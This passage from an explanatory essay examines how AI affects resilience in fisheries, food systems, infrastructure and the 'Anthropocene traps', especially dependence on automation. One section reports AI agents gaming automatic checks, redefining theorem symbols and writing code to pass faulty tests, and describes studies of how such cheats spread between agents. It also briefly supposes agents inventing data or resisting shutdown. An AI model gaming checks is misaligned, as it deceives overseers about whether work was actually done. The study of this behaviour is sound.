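On either account, nobody could have intervened during the event, so supervisors have to set safeguards in advance. But the 2025 findings weaken the claim that fast reactions cause the crashes. They suggest that a market becomes fragile when it runs short of waiting orders, which act as its spare capacity.

The comparison with ecosystems has limits. Trading algorithms can trigger one another within milliseconds, but fish and trees react more slowly. A share price can recover in minutes because it is only what the last buyer paid, while a fish stock has to breed to recover. A market supervisor has less than a second to act, whereas the agency in the illustration had ten years in which acting would have been fairly cheap. The agency failed because it did not know about the decline, so faster reactions would not have helped. A fishery's equivalent of the five-second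 pause would be a quota that fell automatically whenever an independent survey found fewer fish.

Another of Galaz and Pierre's ideas, "hyperfunctionality", fits the fishery better. It describes cases in which one part of a system does its job to such an extreme that it harms the whole, like an overactive gland. Fish-finding software that works so well it depletes the stock would be an example. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Superconnected, complex and ultrafast* (2017) summarizes the responses they discuss for markets as "increasing transparency, slowing down, and decoupling", and notes that all of these have provoked intense disputes. Fishing crews would probably object just as strongly to a limit on their software.

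### The case for faster monitoring

AI's speed can also reduce mismatches. Cumming's examples include information that moves too slowly for the rate at which a system is changing, and AI could clearly help with that.

Suppose each survey of the illustrative stock is typically off by 75 fish, or 15% of the original number, and the errors are independent. With annual surveys, the downward trend takes about 12 years to reach twice its standard error, a common test for distinguishing a trend from chance. With monthly surveys, it takes about six years. The agency would then discover the decline with 437 fish left instead of 354, and could stop it with a quota of 88 instead of 82. Monthly surveys would be a large gain if cheap cameras and image recognition made them affordable, as long as the surveys did not all share a flaw.

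AI can also measure slow changes directly. In their 2025 report, Galaz and colleagues describe NeMO-Net, a NASA project that trained a neural network to map the extent, composition and health of coral reefs from satellite and aircraft images. Repeated maps could reveal a gradual decline that would not show up in tourist numbers or fish sales.

Even the fish-finding software could help. It hid the decline because only the boats used it, but its records would show how much better the boats had become at finding fish. If the fleet shared those records, the agency could correct the catch figures for this. The argument for faster monitoring is therefore strong, provided that someone chooses to monitor the slow variable and has the power to act on the result.

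### Can software warn of a tipping point?

Some researchers hope to detect an approaching tipping point, the threshold at which a regime shift begins. Most of their methods rely on slowing recovery, the warning sign that researchers tested on Peter Lake. If the illustrative fishery has a quota of 80 and warming gradually reduces *r*, the share of a small disturbance that remains after a year rises from about 84% when *r* is 0.40 to 89% at 0.36 and 94% at 0.33. At 0.32 the stock no longer recovers at all, because it can barely support the quota.

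These differences are hard to measure. With 20 yearly readings, an estimate of the 84% figure would typically be off by about 12 percentage points, more than twice the five-point rise to 89%. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, add that the method assumes a slow approach to the threshold, small and simple random disturbances, and a pressure that keeps changing in the same direction. One very bad year can push a system over the threshold without any slowing beforehand. Slowing can also occur without a sudden change afterward. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show the warning signs but have no tipping point of this kind.

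Machine learning might predict tipping points better. Developers use equations to generate thousands of artificial records, some of which end in a tipping point, and train a neural network to distinguish those from the rest. Very different systems slow down in similar ways near a threshold, so the network might recognize the pattern in a real lake, as *Machine learning methods trained on simple models can predict critical transitions* argues. According to Du Plessis and colleagues, such networks detect patterns that simpler statistics miss and can give earlier warnings. But they are still prone to false alarms, especially on data unlike their training data. Some also output a 100% probability of tipping well before the threshold, and it is unclear what that means when people could still reduce the pressure.

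Warning signs have appeared in real lakes. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes a sediment record in which a lake flickered between clear and murky conditions for years before it turned murky for good. In a separate experiment, researchers gradually increased the pressure from fish-eating fish in a Wisconsin lake. As the lake approached a regime shift, its measurements varied more and each became more similar to the one before. Because both lakes changed, cases like these cannot show how often the same signs appear in lakes that do not.

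O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, included both kinds. They assembled long plankton records from nine lakes, among them Windermere in England and Lake Kinneret in Israel. Only four of the 18 plankton communities had abrupt shifts that met the criteria for a tipping point. They tested the warnings on 44 data series that preceded such a shift and 242 that did not. A neural network called EWSNet was right about 41% of the time, which is worse than chance. Its results depended heavily on whether it had been trained on rescaled data.

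| EWSNet version and data | Tipping points it caught | False alarms in the other series |
|---|---|---|
| Not rescaled, monthly | 92% | 80% |
| Not rescaled, yearly | 88% | 94% |
| Rescaled, monthly | 12% | 23% |
| Rescaled, yearly | 8% | 3% |

The 92% is less impressive once false alarms are counted. Suppose that ten lakes out of 100 are approaching a tipping point. The first version in the table would warn correctly about nine of them and raise false alarms at 72 others. A lake with an alarm would have an 11% chance of tipping, compared with 10% for a lake picked at random. The absence of an alarm would be more informative, lowering the chance to about 4%, but only 19 of the 100 lakes would have no alarm.

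The test was demanding in some respects. O'Brien and colleagues did not adapt EWSNet to each lake, as its developers recommend. Some of the series in the second group may also have changed abruptly in other ways, so an alarm there could still have been useful. But the researchers prepared the data in whichever way gave the best results for lakes that did tip. The most successful method, which combined several data series without machine learning, was right 59% of the time with monthly data and 71% with yearly data, but even these figures were too uncertain to rule out chance.

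O'Brien and colleagues suggest that EWSNet could still be useful where missing a tipping point would do more harm than intervening unnecessarily. That seems too favorable, because the system raises an alarm at four out of five lakes that are not about to tip. Du Plessis and colleagues point out that if a precaution costs nothing, people should take it without waiting for a warning. If it is expensive, false alarms waste money and make people less likely to believe the next one. EWSNet's warnings would rarely change what a sensible manager does, so they are rarely worth having.

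A more promising suggestion from the lake study is to measure how stable an ecosystem is, whether or not it has a tipping point. Any unexpected loss of stability gives a manager reason to investigate. Such a loss may also be easier to act on than a predicted threshold, since Du Plessis and colleagues cite evidence that people cooperate less when they are unsure where a threshold lies. For example, a reliable survey showing that a shared fish stock shrank this year may persuade countries to cut their catches sooner than an uncertain forecast of collapse would.

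## How failures spread through connected systems

If a shared fish stock collapses, the crews and towns that depend on it suffer first. The harm can then spread to others connected to them, such as a chicken farmer or a salmon farm on another continent that buys the catch as feed. Trade created most of these links long before AI, but software is now adding more, including some between systems that used to fail separately.

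A farmer with hand-turned valves and paper records can ruin a crop without affecting a neighbor's pumps. In their 2021 paper, Galaz and colleagues explained how AI can let failures spread between farms. Few farms own enough computing power to analyze all their sensor data, so they often send it to a distant data center. The farm then depends on a wireless network, a cloud company and whoever maintains the model, all of which may serve many other farms. They warned of "normal accidents", failures that begin inside a complex system without any attack and spread along its links.

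### Three routes

A failure can spread when one model's faulty output becomes another's input. Suppose a model that maps crops from satellite images mistakes flooded rice fields for open water. A second model uses the map to forecast the harvest and wrongly predicts a shortage. A trading company's software then buys rice abroad, which raises the price. The forecasting and buying software both worked as intended, so testing either one alone would not have revealed the problem.

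Systems can also interact in ways that nobody designed, even when all their data are accurate. Suppose the irrigation software on a thousand farms waits for cheap electricity, and the power company's software lowers the price when demand drops. When the price falls, a thousand pumps start together. Demand jumps, the price rises, the pumps stop, and the cycle begins again. The river that supplies the pumps also rises and falls, which could strand fish. One explanation of flash crashes in share prices involves similar interactions.

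The third route is dependence on a single provider. A dairy, a water company and a supermarket that exchange no data may still stop working on the same morning if they all rent the same software and it fails. This differs from the correlated errors of similar models because the three businesses need not be making similar decisions.

Each route needs its own remedy. An independent check of the crop map would catch the false shortage, but it would not help with the pumps, which need staggered starting times. The dairy needs a second supplier or a way to work by hand.

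Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, also distinguish the failure of one widely used model from failures across several models. They add the risks that arise when companies and governments build AI into platforms and institutions. Schön and colleagues likewise count AI's integration into infrastructure among the mechanisms that amplify environmental harm. Hacker and colleagues criticize the European Union's AI Act for tying systemic risk to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. A small model that ran water pumps across a continent would fall far below that threshold, but its failure could do more damage than that of a much larger chatbot.

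### A simple model of a cascade

How far a failure spreads depends on how many others it causes. Suppose each failure causes *R* further failures on average, and *R* is below 1. The first failure then causes *R* others, those cause *R*² more, and so on. The expected total, including the first, is

$$1 + R + R^2 + R^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

This comes to 2 failures when *R* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 50 when it is 0.98. If *R* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. When *R* is above 1, a single failure in a large system can start a cascade that keeps growing.

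Small changes therefore matter a great deal when *R* is close to 1. Suppose a faulty controller sends data to three other systems, each of which has a 30% chance of failing as a result, and that those systems have similar links of their own. *R* is then 0.9. If every system gains a fourth such link, *R* rises to 1.2. If engineers also add a check that halves the chance of failure on every link, *R* drops to 0.6 and the expected total number of failures drops to 2.5, so a network with more connections can be safer than one with fewer.

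Cascades also vary widely in size. Suppose *R* is 0.98 and the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for independent chance events. The average cascade then involves 50 failures, but about half end after one or two. Only about 6% involve more than 100, and these account for most of the failures. An operator who observes ten cascades has a slightly better than even chance of seeing none that large, and could easily conclude that the system is safe.

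The model gives every component the same *R*, although losing a power station does more damage than losing a soil sensor. It leaves out repairs and assumes an unlimited supply of components that can fail. It also treats failures as independent, although two together may overwhelm a backup that could have handled either one. The values of *R* above are illustrative and were not measured on farms or fisheries.

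The formula also assumes that only one component fails at the start. If *k* components fail at once, the expected total is *k*/(1 − *R*). Faulty outputs and unplanned interactions increase this total by raising *R*. A failure at a shared provider can make *k* so large that the damage is enormous even if none of the initial failures causes another.

### Food, timber and fish as one system

Resilience researchers worried about such cascades before they turned to AI. In 2019 Magnus Nyström and eight co-authors, including Galaz, published a study of the "global production ecosystem", their term for the world's farms, plantations and fisheries linked by trade. *An altered planetary anatomy* (Stockholm Resilience Centre, 2019) summarizes their argument about the system's connectivity, diversity and feedback.

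Fish farms increasingly feed their stock on crops, so a drought or a crop pest outbreak can now reduce the supply of seafood. Livestock and fish farming also rely on few species. Pigs and chickens provide 74% of the world's meat, and about 30 species provide more than 80% of farmed fish and shellfish. Nyström and his co-authors concluded that shocks that once stayed within one place and sector were becoming "globally contagious".

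Folke, Polasky and colleagues (2021) explain in *Our future in the Anthropocene biosphere* that global markets weaken the feedback that would alert buyers when an ecosystem is losing resilience. They add that the food trade has become less modular over 20 years, meaning it divides less clearly into separate regional groups. The group includes several of Nyström's co-authors, so their paper mostly develops the same argument and does little to confirm it independently.

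AI could strengthen all three tendencies. Software that adjusts feed prices within minutes of a new harvest forecast would pass a bad forecast on to fish farms sooner. A program that always recommends the fastest-growing species would reduce variety. Purchasing software that finds a new supplier as soon as a fishery weakens would keep shelves full and make the decline harder to see. These effects are plausible, but Nyström's argument is about trade and intensive production, so it is not evidence that AI has already made the food system more fragile. Nyström also called for supply chains that buyers can trace, and AI might help by matching catches to the waters they came from.

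### What outages and attacks have cost

The best-documented example of dependence on one provider is the outage of July 19, 2024, when the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' computers. The update affected 8.5 million devices (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever*), less than 1% of all Windows machines, but airlines grounded planes and businesses closed. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage disrupted one in four of the 500 largest American companies, including every airline on the list, and cost them $5.4 billion in total (Axios, 2024, *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage*). Parametrix's chief executive put the worldwide loss at up to $15 billion, as Neowin reported. Most of it was uninsured (Gorelick, 2024).

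CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a counting error. The update contained new rules for spotting attacks, one of which required the software on each computer to examine a 21st piece of data. The software received only 20, and its attempt to read the missing one crashed the computer. Earlier rules had accepted any value in the 21st position, so the fault had gone unnoticed. The program that checked new rules also assumed there would be 21.

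CrowdStrike's product uses AI to detect threats, but the company describes the faulty rules as separate from that AI, so the outage was not an AI failure. Each computer crashed after receiving the same file, and none passed the fault to another. In the cascade formula, *k* was 8.5 million. A company that updates an AI model on millions of machines at once could cause the same kind of outage.

Food companies have suffered a series of cyberattacks. Galaz and colleagues cite the ransomware attacks of June 2021, which shut down many American meat plants. Mishra (2026) reported in *Japanese food group Nichirei hit by cyberattack* that a July 2026 attack disrupted the group's frozen-food and logistics operations.

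*Cyberattack destroys food at hundreds of French grocery stores* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that attackers struck at least 400 French supermarkets overnight in October and in some cases raised refrigerator temperatures above 50°C. *Un ciberataque malogra el producto fresco y congelado de varios supermercados franceses* (Agroinformacion, 2026) puts the losses in the millions. Supermarkets in several European countries had similar trouble soon afterward. *European supermarket fridges hit by new cyber attacks* (Bhowmik, 2026) described these incidents as a new wave of attacks, while *European supermarket fridges hit with suspected cyber attack* (Buckingham, 2026) was more cautious about the cause.

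None of these attacks should count as an AI incident without evidence that AI played a part, because an attacker only needs remote access to a refrigerator's temperature setting to spoil the food inside. But the French case does illustrate the danger of connection. When hundreds of stores fail on the same night, the cause is more likely to be a shared weak point than a fault that spread from store to store.

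### A cheat that spreads among AI agents

Failures have spread from one AI system to another in research and testing. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that Google DeepMind set to work on mathematical problems. One agent found that it could redefine a theorem's symbols, turning an unproven conjecture into a trivial statement that the automatic checker accepted. The platform saved every accepted proof in a shared library, and other agents found the fraudulent ones when they looked there for useful techniques. The group soon appeared to have solved all 34 remaining problems.

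It is hard to tell from such incidents whether the agents influenced one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a case in which agents found a message board where others had shared exploits. The agents would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may have influenced them less than it seemed.

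Experiments can separate the two explanations. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. All were preregistered, meaning their designs and predictions were recorded before they began. Agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code to produce the wrong answer needed to pass, which the instructions forbade.

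When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read their teammates' earlier submissions. Of those who saw a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. On one programming problem, 11% of the remaining agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% cheated three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

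The gap between 44% and 2% probably overstates the neighbors' influence. When a problem is easy to cheat on, more agents and more of their neighbors will cheat, even if nobody copies. Vaid's smaller experiments are more convincing evidence of influence because they controlled what each agent saw. In one, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a single teammate's cheat among six submissions. In another, only 2 of 314 agents cheated when their team's shared record was empty.

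The cheating did not always spread. On a second programming problem, no other agent copied the planted cheater. These networks all used the same OpenAI model. In a separate experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. A network that mixed models might therefore keep a cheat from spreading, much as response diversity protects a reef, but Vaid did not test mixed networks.

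Rigged programming tests are very different from managing a reservoir, but agents that share their work could pass on any shortcut that an automatic check accepts. For example, agents that compile water-quality reports might copy a trick for filling in missing readings with plausible numbers. The reports would look complete, and the invented numbers could then enter every model that used them.

### When connections help

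Connections can also reduce the harm from a failure. *Emerging risks identification on food and feed* points out that in a network of trading countries, crops and stocks elsewhere can make up for a failed harvest. *A Global Media Analysis of the Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic* found both effects in the chicken trade. When the pandemic disrupted China's market, exporters elsewhere gained new business, but lockdowns that closed restaurants also hurt farmers far away. Galaz and colleagues likewise thought that decentralized AI might help farms adapt to change, and compared it to Bali's traditional farming systems, which are complex but resilient.

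Many studies of systemic risk call the food system "robust, yet fragile", according to *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*. The system absorbs small shocks well but has become more vulnerable to large ones, partly because a few exporters supply so much of the trade.

An example shows how a network can have both properties. Suppose ten towns each have one pumping station, and each station is out of order 2% of the time, independently of the others. If the towns aren't connected, each loses its water for about seven days a year. If they connect their pipes, the working stations can share the load of a broken one, but suppose they all shut down when the load exceeds what they can pump. The outcome depends on how close to capacity the stations normally run.

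| Normal load on each station | Broken stations the network can survive | Time per year when all ten towns lose water |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of capacity | 3 | 16 minutes |
| 80% of capacity | 2 | 8 hours |
| 90% of capacity | 1 | 6 days |

With plenty of spare capacity, connecting the towns makes their water supply much more reliable. At 90% load, each town still has water slightly more often than it would alone, but all ten lose it together and cannot help one another. An AI system that cut costs by raising the load from 70% to 90% would look successful on almost any day. The same system could protect the towns if its operators told it to keep the load below 70%.

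Information can also either limit failures or help them spread. In Vaid's networks, 12% of the other agents cheated after three rounds when the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, compared with 30% when they didn't. Warnings worked less well once the system had accepted a cheat. In one experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the record marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label. Vaid notes that some of the Google DeepMind agents reported the cheating to the group but had no tools to stop it.

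### Separate sections, backups and manual control

Engineers can keep many of the benefits of connection by dividing a system into sections that can separate in an emergency. The connected towns could install valves that close when the load gets too high, so that a few towns lose their water instead of all ten. But a closed valve also stops towns from helping each other, so someone has to decide in advance when it should close.

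Updates can also be released in stages. After the outage, CrowdStrike began releasing new rules to successively larger groups of computers, pausing between groups to check for problems. If the faulty file had first gone to 1% of the affected machines and the company had stopped there, 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike also gave customers more control over when they receive updates. But until a computer receives a new rule, it remains exposed to the attack that the rule would detect.

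A useful barrier between AI agents has to stop them from seeing each other's faulty work. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw it cheated. Starting afresh with a new agent was more effective. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% also cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, although its record was empty. The rate was 32% for agents whose first record had also been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and proposes studying whether deleting rejected cheats would stop the spread.

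Backups protect against the failure of a shared provider only if they do not depend on that provider. A supermarket that rents a second refrigeration control system from the same company could lose both at once. A simple thermostat with no network connection would be a better backup, because an attacker could not reset it from another country.

Manual control is often the last resort, but it depends on people who still know how to use it. A water company can keep a hand wheel on every sluice gate for decades at little cost, but if nobody has turned one in ten years, the staff may not manage it during a flood. The company therefore also has to pay for regular practice.

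## Practices that become hard to leave: the Anthropocene traps

A water company that stops practicing with its hand wheels saves a little money each year and gradually comes to depend on its software without deciding to. Researchers at the Stockholm Resilience Centre think many practices in modern society have become hard to leave in a similar way. They list 14 "Anthropocene traps", including reliance on automation. The Anthropocene is a common name for the period in which people have become a dominant influence on the planet.

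### From a seabird to a society

The idea of Anthropocene traps comes from biology. In an evolutionary trap, an animal prefers a behavior that once helped it but now lowers its chances of surviving or breeding, because its surroundings have changed faster than its instincts. Some seabirds, for example, swallow floating plastic, which can kill them, because it gives off the same cues as the plankton they eat. *Evolution and sustainability* gives another example, island animals that do not recognize newly introduced predators as a danger.

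Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of the polycrisis*, asked whether industrial societies could be caught in the same way. They measured harm by human well-being instead of survival and breeding, and considered only practices that affect several continents. They counted a practice as a trap if it began as something useful, if it shows signs of harming people's well-being worldwide or researchers have suggested that it will, and if it has a mechanism that, once active, makes the harm harder to escape.

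They proposed that traps develop in four phases, which they illustrated with antibiotics. In the initiation phase, an innovation solves a real problem, as antibiotics did for bacterial infections. In the scaling phase, it spreads and people organize their work around it. Hospitals and farms came to rely on antibiotics, and people turned to one new class of drugs after another. In the masking phase, harm builds up largely unnoticed. Resistant bacteria crossed borders while monitoring was poor and patients took the drugs for granted. In the trapping phase, the innovation becomes extremely hard to abandon and the harm grows. Modern medicine cannot do without antibiotics, but researchers have already linked more than a million deaths to resistance.

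Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues describe many traps as paths that societies find hard to leave, rather than as fixed states like that of the murky lake described earlier. Bacteria and medicine, for example, both keep changing, because bacteria become resistant to new drugs and people then need more new ones.

They identified five mechanisms that can close a trap.

| Mechanism | Why leaving is hard | Example |
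|---|---|---|
| Constraints | Too few alternatives remain | Food production with little response diversity |
| Tipping point | Going back takes a much larger change than the one that caused the shift | Parts of the climate system |
| Conflict | Each party loses by changing alone | Countries that gain in the short term by not cooperating on climate |
| Permanence | An invention is unlikely to disappear completely | Nuclear weapons |
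| Scale mismatch | The harm appears far away or much later | Shoppers who never see the damage done in making what they buy |

### How the researchers chose the traps

The list came from seminars, workshops and questionnaires at the Centre between 2020 and 2022. Twenty-eight employees first suggested 61 processes that shape the Anthropocene. Twelve speakers, some from other institutions, then explained evolutionary ideas in four seminars. Ten researchers, who all co-wrote the paper, proposed traps in writing. Participants in two half-day workshops then combined the proposals and agreed on the criteria.

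Three of the authors then assessed each trap's phase, its trend and its effects on the other traps. They used data, published research and their own judgment, and asked other authors to help settle disagreements. They concluded that ten of the 14 traps were growing and that 12 could already be in the trapping phase, though four of those 12 might only have reached the masking phase.

The assessment by Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues is an organized collection of expert opinion, mostly from one institute. They call it a first step and invite others to scrutinize it. GEDB, a program at the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences that took part in the study, also calls the list of traps "a first scoping effort" in its news item *Evolutionary traps for humanity*.

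### Reliance on automation as a trap

In the automation trap, called technological autonomy in the study, people come to rely on automated systems whose actions no longer fit human needs. The trap does not require an AI with goals of its own. Farmers could fall into it by relying on an irrigation program that keeps maximizing yield while the groundwater runs out.

Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues placed technological autonomy between the scaling and masking stages. They judged it to be growing, because investment in AI and robotics was rising and new products such as generative AI and self-driving cars were appearing. They thought that signs of many future failures might still be hidden, although researchers had already studied how AI can amplify social biases. The only other trap at such an early stage was the loss of trust and cooperation within local communities.

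Researchers have traced the technology traps to a loop in which people use new technology to solve problems caused by earlier technology. For example, a farm that automates its irrigation may add sensors to catch the software's mistakes, then more software to check the sensors. Each addition may be an improvement, but together they make the system harder for a person to take over.

Globaia's *The Anthropocene Traps*, an online guide to the study, describes how this trap might progress. The trap began with automation that cut costs, and scaled up as annual AI investment grew from roughly $5 billion to $176 billion in a decade. In the masking phase, people document failures such as biased decisions but rarely change how they use AI systems. The trap would close when people could no longer switch these systems off.

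### How sensible steps lead to lock-in

This could happen without anyone making an obvious mistake. Suppose a water company installs control software at a time when 40 of its operators can run the network by hand. Each year, 15% of those who still have the skill retire or forget it, and training a replacement costs $100,000. The company later finds that the software pumps too much groundwater, which costs it $300,000 a year more than the software saves.

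Returning to manual control would cost about $600,000 after one year, $1.5 million after three and $3.2 million after ten. A manager who looks five years ahead would expect to avoid $1.5 million in losses by going back, so it stops being worthwhile after about three years. One who looks 20 years ahead would expect to avoid $6 million, more than the cost of retraining all 40 operators. If the company had kept 30 operators in practice, going back would never cost more than $1 million, and both managers would do it.

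The example connects technological autonomy to short-termism, another of the 14 traps. The same software traps the manager who looks five years ahead but not the one who looks 20 years ahead. Technological autonomy may also increase short-termism, which Globaia lists among the traps that this autonomy makes worse. For example, software that reports savings every day could encourage managers to pay less attention to costs that appear years later.

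The patient manager may eventually run out of time too. After 13 years, fewer than five of the original operators could still work by hand, perhaps too few to train the others. Schön and colleagues describe lock-in as a stricter form of path dependence, in which earlier choices effectively rule out the alternatives. The company becomes more path-dependent each year, and is locked in once nobody can teach operators to work by hand.

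Infrastructure lock-in is a separate trap in the study, in which equipment becomes harmful but people keep it because they have already spent so much on it. Schön and colleagues say this could apply to AI, since its physical equipment is expensive, lasts for years and is costly to replace. They also describe a less visible lock-in, in which a dominant approach to AI influences industry standards, what students learn and which research gets funding. A company that wanted a simpler system might then struggle to find anyone who could build it. These investments and habits would remain even if the software were deleted.

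Technological autonomy could also strengthen what the study calls the simplification trap, in which specialization produces uniform systems that are vulnerable to shocks. If an advisory app steered a whole region from sorghum to corn, sorghum mills might close and seed companies might stop selling sorghum. A farmer who no longer trusted the app would then find it hard to switch back to sorghum. As long as other farmers followed the app's advice, mills and seed companies would have little reason to return to the crop.

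### Counting the connections

The three assessors also judged how each trap affects each of the other 13, which gives 182 pairs. They found an effect in 87 pairs. According to the paper, 83 of these effects amplify another trap and 6 dampen one, but those figures add up to 89, not 87.

The correct count is probably 81 amplifying effects and 6 dampening ones. The paper's abstract gives these as 45% and 3% of all pairs, which fits 81 but not 83. Globaia, which used the study's supplementary tables, reports that 93% of the effects are amplifying and 7% dampening, which also fits. Globaia's simulation *The Anthropocene Strait* (2026) repeats the 95% and 5% printed in the main text. On any of these figures, the assessors thought that traps usually make one another worse.

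They found that technological autonomy, division (conflict between countries), short-termism and overconsumption each amplify eight other traps. If there are 81 such links in total, the average trap amplifies just under six others. Globaia names five of the traps that technological autonomy amplifies: existential technology, division, disinformation, short-termism and the loss of local social capital. For instance, autonomous weapons could make an arms race more dangerous.

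Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that tackling a few of the most connected traps could ease several others. That may be true, but counting how many other traps each one affects is weak evidence for it, because the count ignores how strong the effects are. A trap with eight slight effects scores higher than one with two devastating effects. It is also easier to imagine how one global problem might worsen another than to establish that it does.

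*Artificial Intelligence in the polycrisis* applies all 14 traps to AI and concludes that it can both strengthen and counteract them. AI may improve ecological research and information gathering, but it may also intensify the pursuit of growth, arms races and people's separation from nature. A single score can hide these opposing effects. The preprint argues that AI's role in the polycrisis, a set of crises that worsen one another, depends heavily on political and economic institutions.

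### Has dependence grown since the study?

AI use has grown sharply since the study appeared in 2023, most clearly in the companies that develop it. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) cites a securities filing by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to the filing, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, while engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work. In the third quarter of 2026, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

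Research has changed quickly too. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, compared with under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models.

These figures show rapid scaling, but not that Anthropic is trapped. If its engineers returned to their 2024 pace, they would produce about 98% less code, though the amount of code is a poor measure of useful work. The company would lose a great deal, but it could still function if its engineers remembered how to program and understood the code Claude had written. Neither figure measures these abilities. An AI developer is also an unusual case because it has strong reasons to use its own product.

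By contrast, *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (Revelio Labs, 2026) found that call center employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Most of the workforce that could take over from a failed chatbot is therefore still there for now.

Better evidence would come from drills in which an organization worked without AI for a week. If the organization took longer to restore normal service each year, its dependence would be deepening. The case for moving technological autonomy into the trapping phase would be strong if organizations in several important sectors knew that a system was doing serious harm, tried to stop using it and could not. The 2026 figures clearly show the scaling phase, but they do not show that this has happened.

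### Permanence and the off switch

Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues chose permanence as the mechanism for technological autonomy, but it does not fully explain why people would be unable to stop. Permanence here means that technologies rarely disappear once invented, and that digital storage makes forgetting them even less likely. This is convincing as a claim about knowledge, because even if every government banned large language models, someone would still have the papers that explain how to build them.

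People can stop using a technology without forgetting how it works. Chemists still know how to make the CFCs that governments banned. Countries have also reduced their stocks of nuclear warheads, although none can erase the knowledge of how to build one.

Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026 after several of them entered a construction closure. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, while its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. People could stop this one use of the technology because human drivers and ordinary cars were still available.

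Permanence is also little help in identifying when society becomes trapped. The knowledge behind an invention is hard to erase almost as soon as people share it, so the mechanism would already be active in the first phase, and something else has to change before society is trapped.

The water company was trapped by the loss of its operators, which fits the study's definition of constraints better than permanence. Globaia's explanation relies partly on the same mechanism, since Globaia warns that a sector's human expertise may be gone once the sector has automated. Conflict could also matter, because an AI company that slowed down alone might lose customers to its rivals, even if all of them would prefer to slow down together. These two mechanisms make the trap more plausible and also suggest remedies, such as keeping people in practice or agreeing on common limits. An AI that actively prevented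 people from switching it off would be a more serious kind of permanence, but the study offers no evidence of one.

### Would other experts reach the same conclusions?

The phases are hard to measure. Rising investment indicates that a technology is spreading, but not which phase it has reached, because investment can keep rising through scaling, masking and trapping. Masking is especially hard to identify because an observer who sees no harm cannot easily tell whether it is hidden or absent. The study reports an average phase of 3.67 across the 14 traps, but this figure has little meaning because it treats the step from scaling to masking as equal to the step from masking to trapping, and each trap has its own criteria.

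Sources based on the same study can report different phases for the same trap. Globaia puts infrastructure lock-in at phase 3, while the paper's main table puts it between 3 and 4. For overconsumption, Globaia gives 3 to 4 and the paper gives 4. These differences are small, but they matter because the line between masking and trapping is the most important one in the framework and determines how many traps count as advanced.

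Researchers could test the judgments by asking engineers, economists, historians and AI specialists to score the traps separately, without seeing the published answers. An economist who thinks that growth still improves most people's lives might reject the study's "growth-for-growth" trap. The experts would have to agree on much more than half of the pairs, because two people who each marked 48% of them at random as having an effect would agree about half the time.

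A fair test would also include practices that societies managed to leave. CFCs began as a useful invention, spread around the world and caused harm that was hard to see at first, yet governments phased them out. A study that looks only for traps cannot show how often practices in the scaling or masking phase become traps. Without knowing how often this happens, we have reason to look more closely at automation if it is in phase 2 or 3, but we cannot conclude that people will lose the ability to stop using it.

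Some later work tries to make these ideas more exact. *Towards a theory of coupled sociopolitical events-planetary boundaries, crises, policrisis* (2025) describes crises mathematically, in the hope of comparing them objectively, but leaves the details of the connection to Anthropocene traps for later. In *Position* (2026), the computer scientist María Pérez-Ortiz argues that early design choices and commercial incentives can establish behaviors that continue even after the harm becomes clear. She also makes the testable claim that AI systems are more likely to worsen instability than reduce it if their designers ignore systemic consequences. The traps framework would benefit from similar predictions, for example that the cost of returning to manual work rises fastest where companies stop training people to do it.

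Søgaard Jørgensen has since led a study of whether societies have the means to escape these traps. According to Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Beyond Iran* (2026), the researchers examined 23 capacities from earlier resilience research, some for adapting to disruption and others for changing its causes. They found that traps can weaken these capacities, as when misinformation erodes the trust people need to act together. They were also unsure whether the capacities were sufficient for technological systems that change quickly.

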